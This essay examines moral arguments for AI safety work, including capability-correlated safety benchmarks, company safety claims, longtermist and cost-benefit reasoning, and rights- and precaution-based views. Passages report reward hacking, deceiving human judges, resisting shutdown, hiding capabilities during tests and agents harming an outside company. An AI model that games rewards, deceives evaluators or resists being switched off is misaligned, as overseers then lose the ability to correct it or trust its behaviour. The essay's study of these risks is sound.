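The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could report a better result on this "safety" test just by building a more capable model. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where knowing less counts as safer, the correlation was close to −0.9, so more capable models tended to score as less safe. The correlation was only about 0.2 for one measure of whether models' confidence matched their accuracy. The models are now old, but researchers can repeat the method on new ones.

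A safety gain can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. If the hospitals' dose checker misses fewer overdoses because it knows more about drugs, patients are safer. The correlation only shows that the gain might have come without any special effort on safety. How well a model can be monitored is a more useful measure of that effort, because OpenAI says that monitoring becomes harder as capability grows, so a company that improved it would probably have had to work at it.

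In the other meaning, which resembles "greenwashing", a company exaggerates how much it does for safety. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* raises this suspicion about Anthropic without using the word. It notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or can check when the run begins. In its prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. After its stock-market listing, it presented the delay as leadership on safety. It also continued to release products. The author does believe that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

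None of this shows that Anthropic exaggerated, but an outsider could hardly tell if it had. Outsiders have scrutinized OpenAI's claims a little more. During a pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI told them it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times, the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

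## The moral argument from how much is at stake

Many people who call AI safety a moral duty base that claim on how much could be lost. The best-known statement of this view is a single sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In it, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others declared that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

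The sentence gives no probability and no reasons. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said in a preamble that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion. Someone could sign whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 50 per cent, so the signatures are evidence that well-informed people took the risk seriously, but not of how large they thought it was.

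The argument behind the sentence is roughly this:

1. Advanced AI poses a real chance of catastrophe.
2. Work done now can lower that chance.
3. The loss would be vast.
4. People ought to prevent vast losses when they can do so at modest cost.
5. So people ought to do the work.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war supports the fourth step. Governments already pay for vaccine research and weapons inspections to prevent disasters that probably won't happen this year. Anyone who approves of that spending needs a reason to treat AI differently, for example, that the risk is smaller or costs more to reduce.

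### What experts think the chance is

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley collect several estimates of the risk from AI. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent over the next century. A year later Joseph Carlsmith put it at more than 10 per cent before 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment.

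Others are far more pessimistic. According to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't settle on a figure himself, and runs his calculations for seven starting risks between 1 and 99 per cent.

These people are partly answering different questions, because they use different deadlines and count different outcomes. Most of the estimates are also products of several guesses. Ord multiplied a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Someone who agreed with him about the timing but put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent would get 1 per cent overall.

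No one can check either guess against past cases. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge a further problem with surveys. In an earlier one, machine-learning researchers gave implausibly different answers when the organisers slightly reworded the questions.

The estimates by Ord, Carlsmith and the survey respondents all predate ChatGPT. Shulman and Thornley note that AI was already beating forecasts in 2022, when results on two of four benchmarks fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90 per cent chance a year earlier. Faster progress is a reason to raise Ord's first number, the chance that human-level AI arrives, but it is much less informative about his second.

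### Counting future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. David Thorstad recalls in *High risk, low reward* that Parfit thought the second would be many times worse. Survivors of the first war can rebuild, but extinction also prevents every life that would have come later.

Bostrom drew practical conclusions from this in two papers. He describes his 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays to technology can in theory be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years if it avoided extinction. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would then add ten million years on average, so a delay of a million years to achieve it would be worthwhile.

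In 2013 he made a more striking claim, which Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, quotes. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, Bostrom wrote, has an expected value at least a hundred times that of a million human lives. The claim requires a future with at least this many lives:

100,000,000 lives ÷ 0.00000001 = 10,000,000,000,000,000 lives

That is ten quadrillion. If ten billion people lived in each century, humanity would reach it after 100 million years.

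Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill generalized this kind of reasoning in 2021. According to their thesis, "axiological strong longtermism", in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often cite reducing existential risk as the best example.

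According to Shulman and Thornley, the usual argument relies on three claims about future people: we should expect an enormous number of them, their lives will be good on average, and a future with more good lives is better. Many people reject the third claim. They think we should make people happy but have no reason to create more happy people, since nobody suffers by never being born.

People's opinions about how bad extinction would be are easy to change. In a 2019 survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, which Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. This could mean that most people would accept the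 longtermist view if they thought about it, or that they have no settled view.

Shulman and Thornley instead object that the argument "overshoots". If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, and train people in permanently isolated colonies to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Voters would throw such a government out. This makes the longtermist argument a poor basis for a democracy's policy, though it doesn't show that the argument is false.

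### Counting only people alive now

They therefore offer an argument that works even if future people don't matter. It relies on the value of a statistical life, which American agencies use to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

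Suppose a policy lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill every American by 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million people and $10 million per life, the benefit is:

330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one is therefore at least 5/9, and the same policy saves 181,500 American lives on average instead of 330,000. At the department's lowest value of $7 million per life, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Agencies also discount future benefits. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, a 7 per cent annual discount reduces it to $646 billion.

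They compare this with a cost of less than $400 billion over a decade, for measures against nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. About 80 per cent of the years of American life that the measures would save are those of people already alive, and these years alone are worth about $517 billion. On assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

A favourable cost-benefit analysis does not by itself create a duty to act, so the moral argument depends on a comparison with what governments already do. Shulman and Thornley say their measures would save lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules. If so, a government that thinks it must protect people from dangerous cars would have at least as strong a reason to protect them from catastrophes.

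The 0.1-point reduction is an assumption. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that differ only in the facts we are unsure about, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar and admit that a full defence would need more space.

The figure also covers the whole package, while AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost. At the cautious valuation, the AI measures alone would break even if they lowered the risk by:

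$10 billion ÷ $646 billion × 0.1 percentage points ≈ 0.0015 percentage points

That is about one world in 65,000, so if the low price is right, the case for the AI measures is stronger than the case for the package.

A less obvious problem with the death toll is that Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's 10 per cent as the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people, when it is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential. An AI takeover could leave most people alive but permanently powerless, which would be terrible but would not appear in a count of deaths.

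They also think longtermists should be content with this argument in politics. In their view, the best ways of reducing existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and further spending would achieve less and less. Longtermists could still persuade people to pay for things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges in which survivors could rebuild civilisation. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, this would raise $1.65 billion annually.

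### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction this century usually weakens the longtermist case, although longtermists often say the risk is high and suppose that this strengthens their case. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction.

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Getting through the present one is therefore worth 5*v*: one *v* for this century and four for those that follow. Now suppose safety work cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through rises by two percentage points, so the gain is:

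0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*

If the risk were 2 per cent a century, cutting it by a tenth would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points. But humanity could expect a longer future, so surviving this century would be worth 50*v*, and the gain would again be 0.1*v*. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* times *v*, whatever the level of risk, because a higher risk makes the reduction larger but the expected future shorter.

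Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. Getting through this century is then worth about 1,000*v*, and the same two-point reduction in risk is worth about 20*v*, which is 200 times as much. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils" hypothesis for the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall steeply. The table shows how much the value of cutting this century's risk by one tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, depends on the details.

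| What happens to the risk later | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| It stays at 20% for ever | 0.1*v* |
| It stays at 20%, but the value of each century grows steadily (2*v*, 3*v* and so on) | 0.5*v* |
| It falls to 0.1% after one century | 20*v* |
| It falls to 0.1% after two centuries | 16*v* |
| It falls to 0.1% after ten centuries | 2.8*v* |
| It falls to 0.1% after twenty centuries | 0.4*v* |
| It falls only to 1%, after two centuries | 1.6*v* |

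Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. The first will be safe if she survives the weekend, so she should spend a lot on surviving it. The second has to survive a whole year before he is safe, so he will almost certainly die whatever he does, and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

The argument then depends on whether the risk will fall soon and sharply. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds them all too weak. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither explained in detail how this would reduce the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts that richer societies will spend more on safety, but it assumes that consumption drives the risk, whereas people worried about AI think technology does. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a superintelligent machine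 that had conquered the Earth could probably also reach Mars.

The fourth reason, which matters most for AI, is that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. He sets this aside as too large a question for one paper. If humanity has to make the transition to superintelligence only once, the risk from it might well fall sharply afterwards. But one safe system wouldn't stop somebody from building an unsafe one later, and an authority powerful enough to prevent that would be dangerous itself. A longtermist who relies on the 20*v* figure needs to show how AI would end the dangerous period despite these problems.

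According to a *Summary* of another of his papers, *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad thinks the leading models leave out morally relevant factors and so exaggerate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. Bostrom's figure of ten quadrillion future lives shows how easily this can happen. Even at a risk of only 0.1 per cent a century, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years, and at ten billion lives a century, it would have to last a hundred times that long to reach ten quadrillion.

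Still, 0.1*v* is a great deal. If a century contains about ten billion lives, a tenth of its value is comparable to a billion lives. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing the risk has *astronomical* value, and he allows that some measures may be worthwhile even if we count only people alive today. His objection therefore does not affect Shulman and Thornley's argument.

### Tiny probabilities

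Bostrom calculated in 2013 that a one-in-100-million chance of preventing extinction is worth 100 million lives. A government that acted on this would accept the certain deaths of a million people in exchange for that chance, and their deaths would almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism, because it allows a large enough benefit to justify any sacrifice, however unlikely the benefit is.

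One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but this also has strange results. Suppose a government ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and a thousand separate projects would each lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. The government would reject every project, although together they would lower the chance by one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives on average.

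Another reply is that the relevant probabilities aren't tiny. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates to calculate that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. This reply works well for a government, which might lower the risk by one in a thousand. It works less well for a single researcher or donor, whose chance of making the difference is far smaller.

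Counting only people alive now greatly reduces the problem, because it limits how many lives can be at stake. A one-in-100-million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 80 lives in expectation, so nobody would sacrifice a million lives for it. Longtermists, who count future people too, have no such limit. They also face the practical difficulty that no evidence could show that a project lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million rather than raising it by the same amount.

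### Doubts about the risk and the remedy

The argument's first premise is that the danger is real. Shulman and Thornley support it with cases of reward hacking and similar failures. One program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another system used a camera angle to make human judges think its robot hand was completing a task. Researchers trained a third to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, but when they moved the coin, they found that the system had learned to go right instead. Shulman and Thornley argue that a much more capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to behave well in training and to resist people who tried to switch it off.

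The examples are harmless, though, and the step from them to catastrophe relies mostly on theory. Dario Amodei, who takes AI risk seriously, writes in an essay that Haggstrom quotes that he is "somewhat skeptical of this overly theoretical mode of thinking". In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out to be wrong. Haggstrom replies that if laboratory work has given Amodei reason to think that the predictions will fail in humanity's favour, he owes the public the details. And if Amodei is right that AI behaviour is hard to predict from first principles, confident predictions of safety are suspect too.

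The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 adds to the older examples because OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company without anyone intending it. The attack is much weaker evidence that an AI system could overcome a determined human response.

The argument based on people alive now can hold even if the risk is much lower than Ord's estimate of 10 per cent a century, or about 1 per cent a decade. If the risk were a hundred times lower, spending $10 billion on the AI measures would still be justified if they removed about 15 per cent of it. If it were a thousand times lower, even removing all of it would not justify the spending.

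Doubts about the second premise, that work now can reduce the risk, are harder to answer. Safety measures sometimes backfire. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection technology, which Ord thinks might make an impact more likely because miners or armies could use it to move asteroids towards the Earth.

Something similar could happen with AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company would launch a system with a 5 per cent chance of disaster but not one with a 10 per cent chance. A technique that cuts the risk from 10 to 5 per cent would then lead the company to launch.

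Shulman and Thornley are optimistic mainly because so few people have tried to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. They put spending on it at under $100 million a year, so they expect the first useful measures to be cheap. That figure relies on an estimate for 2020 and is probably out of date. They also point out that measures overlap. If two precautions would each halve a 1 per cent risk, the first removes half a percentage point and the second only a quarter. But research can also show which precautions don't work, so doubt about whether a precaution will work is a better reason to spend carefully than to spend nothing.

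### The cost of delay

The duty in the original argument applies only when the sacrifice is modest. A $10 billion research programme is a modest sacrifice for a rich country. Slowing AI down might not be, since it could delay cures for diseases. Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to establish the longtermist argument, has recently argued that delay could lead to a great many deaths.

He rejects the comparison of building superintelligence with Russian roulette, and compares it with risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, and superintelligence might learn to prevent most of these deaths. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence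 immediately, compared with never launching it, then lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone, *x*, satisfies:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97 per cent

This number depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the same formula would give a limit of 33 per cent. The original number also depends on treating the choice as now or never, when the question is usually whether to wait.

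If superintelligence would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean roughly 62 million more deaths, at 170,000 a day. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Counting lives alone, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only half the deaths, a reduction of about 0.4 points would be enough.

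Bostrom models the timing in more detail by counting years of life. In his models, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible when the initial risk is low. The best launch date is later when the risk is high and safety research is making fairly slow progress. If there is almost no progress, waiting achieves little, so an early launch is often best even at a high risk. The best date is generally later if distant years count for less, or if people value each extra year less than the one before.

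He also argues that researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. The old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, so giving extra weight to the worst-off makes the best launch date earlier.

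Haggstrom finds this reckless. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom's patient also chooses the operation for himself, whereas a company that launches superintelligence chooses for everyone. Haggstrom thinks the company should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people.

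He also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Including them changes the answer, because if humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk of extinction by only one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom doesn't deny this. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to study timing from the standpoint of existential risk as well, but left that for later work that "might never get done". Replying to criticism in the discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, though it might be one part of a more plausible view.

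He also says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. A pause could push research into secret military programmes, or come too early and discredit later pauses. It could also let computing power build up, so that AI advances more suddenly when the pause ends. These dangers should concern people who count future generations too, because a badly designed pause could raise the risk of extinction.

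These sums are hard to apply to real decisions, such as Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run from November to January. If the delay postponed a superintelligence that would have ended all deaths by two months, about ten million more people would die, and the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.13 percentage points to be worthwhile. But if Anthropic's rivals carried on, superintelligence might arrive on the same date. The delay would then do very little harm, but it would make the world safer only if Anthropic's model might have been the dangerous one or if other companies followed its example.

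## The moral argument from rights, consent and precaution

The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. The only available repairman can stop the leak, but he would then have a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion. If the manager releases the gas outside instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to 10, so a manager who only wants to minimise expected deaths will send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

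Some arguments for AI safety start from the idea that it matters who bears a risk, who gains from it and whether the people at risk were asked, as well as how many lives are saved or lost overall. Someone could accept every estimate that favours building superintelligence soon and still think a company would wrong people by doing so.

### The trouble with a right against risk

A man who fires a rifle blindly across his neighbours' garden wrongs them even if he hits no one. This suggests that people have a right not to be put at serious risk by others, as well as a right not to be injured. But in 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can violate a right. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive through a town, because every car slightly raises the risk of death for its residents.

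One could ignore risks below some limit, such as one in a million. Nozick replied that believers in rights accept no such limit for harms that are certain, since stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Hansson grants that a slight chance of a great harm is different from a slight harm, but objects that nothing in a theory of rights determines where to put the limit. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks for the solution in the idea of risk instead, and distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. This distinction might explain why careful driving seems different from shooting blindly, even when harm is equally likely.

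Requiring consent doesn't solve the problem either. If people needed the actual agreement of everyone in town to drive a car or heat a house with coal, any resident could stop them. Hansson expects the result to be "a society of stalemates".

### Hansson's test

Hansson keeps the right against risk but lets other considerations override it, and asks when they do. He reaches his answer by trying out five rules, each of which repairs a fault in the one before:

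1. The total benefits must outweigh the risk. This would let a factory endanger its neighbours whenever distant customers gained enough.
2. The benefits to the exposed person herself must outweigh the risk. This protects her, but it stops strangers from driving, because she gains nothing from their trips.
3. Alternatively, she may be part of a system in which several people face the same risk and she gains overall. Drivers can now endanger one another, but people still can't exchange different risks. She may live beside a factory whose product she never buys, while one of its customers lives beside the factory that supplies her.
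4. The risk must be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This permits such exchanges. It also permits a society where one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that she gets a fair share of the advantages.

The fifth rule, which Hansson proposes and calls preliminary, changes what the person imposing the risk has to show. A factory owner, for example, must justify the exposure to each neighbour and cannot simply show that the total benefits outweigh the total risks.

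Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise leads to medicines that give a farmer in Malawi two more years of life. He has 40 years left. His life expectancy goes from 40 years to:

0.99 × 42 = 41.6 years

The risk works to his advantage, and so satisfies the fourth rule, only if he can get the medicines. If he can't afford them, he bears the same 1 per cent risk without the benefit. Even if he gets them, the fifth rule may still forbid the risk, because investors might gain fortunes from a danger they share equally with him.

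The way companies now develop advanced AI probably fails this test. People already benefit from AI, including from free chatbots, but nobody guarantees the farmer a share of the larger gains that are supposed to justify the larger risks. He also has no say in the rules, whereas a pedestrian can vote for a lower speed limit. Hansson's test does not rule out advanced AI altogether, because a developer could answer both complaints without stopping, for example by accepting a binding duty to share the benefits and submitting to a regulator that represented the people exposed to the risks.

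A weakness of this test is that a developer can choose how broadly to define the "system". Modern industrial society works to almost everyone's advantage, so almost any new risk would pass if the developer counted vaccines and electricity among the benefits. It seems fairer to ask whether the farmer is better off in a society that takes this particular risk than in one that doesn't. Answering that question requires an estimate of the risk, which the rights argument seemed at first to avoid.

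### Complaints before and after the harm

Contractualists ask which principles people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Scanlon compares individual people's complaints without adding them together, so a million small annoyances cannot outweigh one death.

The point at which people state their complaints makes a great difference. Suppose a medical chatbot would save each of a million people a day's wait for advice but expose each to a one-in-a-million risk of death from a wrong answer. The expected number of deaths is one, and if the risks are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one person dies.

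If we judge the principle by each person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view), nobody has much of a complaint. People run a risk of about that size by driving a few hundred kilometres, and many would run it to save a day. But if we judge it by the losses of those who end up harmed (the *ex post* view), the person who dies has lost her life, while the strongest complaint on the other side is a day's wait. She could reasonably reject the principle, so releasing the chatbot would be wrong.

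Both views have difficulties, which James (2012) presents as a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. If contractualists allow *ex post* complaints, they can hardly justify most public policy, since almost every road or vaccine programme kills somebody. If they allow only *ex ante* complaints, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the chatbot case the advice is the same, because everyone has the same risk and the same benefit.

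The *ex ante* view does differ when the risks are unequal, but not always in an attractive way. In a case from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, officials must release a hazard over either Florida, where it will certainly cost a man named Bob Johnson a leg, or California, where it will expose each of 40 million people to a small risk of death. If that risk is one in a million, Bob has the strongest complaint beforehand, because certainly losing a leg is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The *ex ante* view would therefore require the officials to choose California, even though about 40 people would die.

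In an AI catastrophe, unlike the chatbot case, everyone would die together or not at all. If the chatbot instead had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all million users at once, each user's prospects would be the same as before, and so would the *ex ante* verdict. But there would almost certainly be no victim. An *ex post* contractualist who discounts complaints by the chance that anyone will have them would therefore take this shared risk far less seriously than the separate ones, although the expected toll is the same. One who does not discount complaints would have to forbid both kinds of risk, and driving too. The *ex post* view is therefore more useful for everyday harms from AI than for extinction.

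On the *ex ante* view, whether a risk of extinction is permissible depends heavily on its probability. If advanced AI gave each person a 10 per cent chance of an early death, most healthy people could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it, but they could not if the chance were one in a million.

Compensation can also affect whether imposing a risk is justified. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines when people could justify routine, beneficial but risky activities to each other. A fund for the families of the chatbot's victims would weaken the complaint against releasing it, though those who died could not receive the money, and after an extinction no one could.

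### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passenger first, and a sensible passenger would refuse. Writing just before the release of GPT-5, Häggström objected that Sam Altman had asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

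No catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5, but this is weak evidence that the release was safe, since the taxi would also land safely 99 times in 100. The comparison assumes that the release carried a serious risk, though, and Häggström concedes that nobody has reliable probabilities for a new model. He thinks developers should have to show before a release that the risk is small.

The developers can't plead ignorance. Häggström notes that in 2023 Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Amodei's figure was for the transition to advanced AI as a whole, so it doesn't show that he thought any single product was that dangerous. But small risks from single products also accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction for the benefits of AI,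 a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". If developers applied it separately to each new model, and the risks were independent, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be:

0.98³⁵ ≈ 49 per cent

Aaronson meant his limit to apply to AI development as a whole. But it is his personal limit, and another person might accept only a hundredth of that risk.

Häggström accepts that individual consent is unworkable here. A patient can refuse medical treatment, but if any one person could refuse a new technology on behalf of everyone else, progress would stop. He asks instead for the democratic consent of the population, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

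American voters could authorise American companies to take the risk, but it also falls on Kenyans, who have no vote in American elections. Even a worldwide majority might not be entitled to accept a risk of death for the minority. Still, governments do impose some deadly risks on people who voted against them, for instance when they approve a nuclear power station. Many people think this is acceptable if the public can question the decision, challenge it in court and remove the politicians who made it. No company has comparable authority over the public. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece, accuses AI companies of hypocrisy because Amodei presents the race as one between democracy and autocracy while the companies deploy dangerous technology without the public's consent.

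Developers usually reply that someone else would build the systems anyway. Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". If that is true, one company's restraint would achieve little. But the complaint was that developers lack the authority to build these systems, and they don't gain it because someone else would build them. Häggström likens companies that reason this way to players in a prisoner's dilemma who never cooperate.

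A better version of the reply is that the company would build the system more safely. If a rival's system would carry a 10 per cent risk and the company's only 5 per cent, everyone has reason to prefer that the company builds its system first. This argument works only if the company replaces its rival rather than adding another competitor. The industry's history makes that doubtful, since by Häggström's account distrust of DeepMind helped to produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then produced Anthropic and xAI. Even if one of these companies is the safest, it shouldn't be the judge of that. Amodei's proposal that a public authority should be able to block a dangerous model would partly meet this objection, but until such an authority exists, the companies are still deciding for everyone.

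### Jonas and the precautionary principle

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the German philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology had become powerful enough to endanger the whole future of humanity, and that ethics therefore needed a new rule. He held that people should act only in ways that are compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth. They may risk their own lives, but not the existence of humankind. On this view, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive would not authorise a real risk of extinction, because the vote would leave out the generations that might never exist.

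Jonas also recommended a "heuristic of fear", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes as giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics object that anyone who regularly discounts good news will end up with false beliefs. Defenders answer that regulators can reasonably use a different standard of evidence from scientists, because regulators mainly want to prevent harm while scientists are looking for the truth. For example, an airline that suspects a serious engine fault will ground the plane without waiting for proof.

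Governments have adopted a milder version of this idea as the precautionary principle. They did so partly because of asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of lung disease until it was too late for many workers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that the principle, in its legal sense, covers dangers that scientists reasonably suspect but have not established. Governments may take protective measures against such dangers, and often should.

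How much the precautionary principle requires depends on its wording. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wanted precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and considers doing nothing as one of the options.

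People have drawn different conclusions about AI from the precautionary principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses it to argue that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) uses it to ask whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence, since general intelligence may have been a disadvantage in evolution. That premise is speculative, but the paper is right that research on how to align such a system doesn't settle whether to build it.

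### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. In the cases that matter, every option creates some risk, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction "and everything in between". Applied to AI, it would forbid a government from letting companies train more powerful models, which risks a catastrophe, and also from stopping them, because some patients may then die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

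Sunstein does not reject precaution completely. In *The Paralyzing Principle* he concedes that it might do some good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and a reviewer in America notes that he supports a separate "anti-catastrophe principle".

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that the principle is mainly about the burden of proof. Companies would have to investigate the dangers of their products before anyone was harmed, but would not have to eliminate every risk.

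For advanced AI, though, even this might amount to a halt. Häggström gives three reasons why developers' present tests could not meet the burden. Testers can't try every situation a model will face. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Testers also have to use the model before they know whether it is safe to use. These are good reasons to doubt a company that claims to have proved its model safe, but a regulator could still ask for less than proof.

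### Gardiner's narrower principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered objections like Sunstein's in 2006 by restricting the precautionary principle to certain cases. His version uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The scores below are imaginary, and higher is better.

| | The system is dangerous | The system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch now** | −1,000 | 100 |
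| **Test for a year, then decide** | −10 | 90 |

Maximin favours testing, because −10 is better than −1,000. Weighing the outcomes by their probabilities also favours testing if the chance that the system is dangerous is above 1 per cent. Below that, launching is better on average, and someone who knew the chance was one in a million would be foolish to wait. But if nobody can tell whether the chance is 0.01 or 10 per cent, nobody can tell which option is better on average, and it is reasonable to concentrate on the worst case.

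As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, Gardiner sets four conditions for using maximin:

- People can't know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that nobody has to guard against fantasies.

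This answers Sunstein in cases where only one option could lead to an intolerable outcome. The regulator then knows which risk to avoid.

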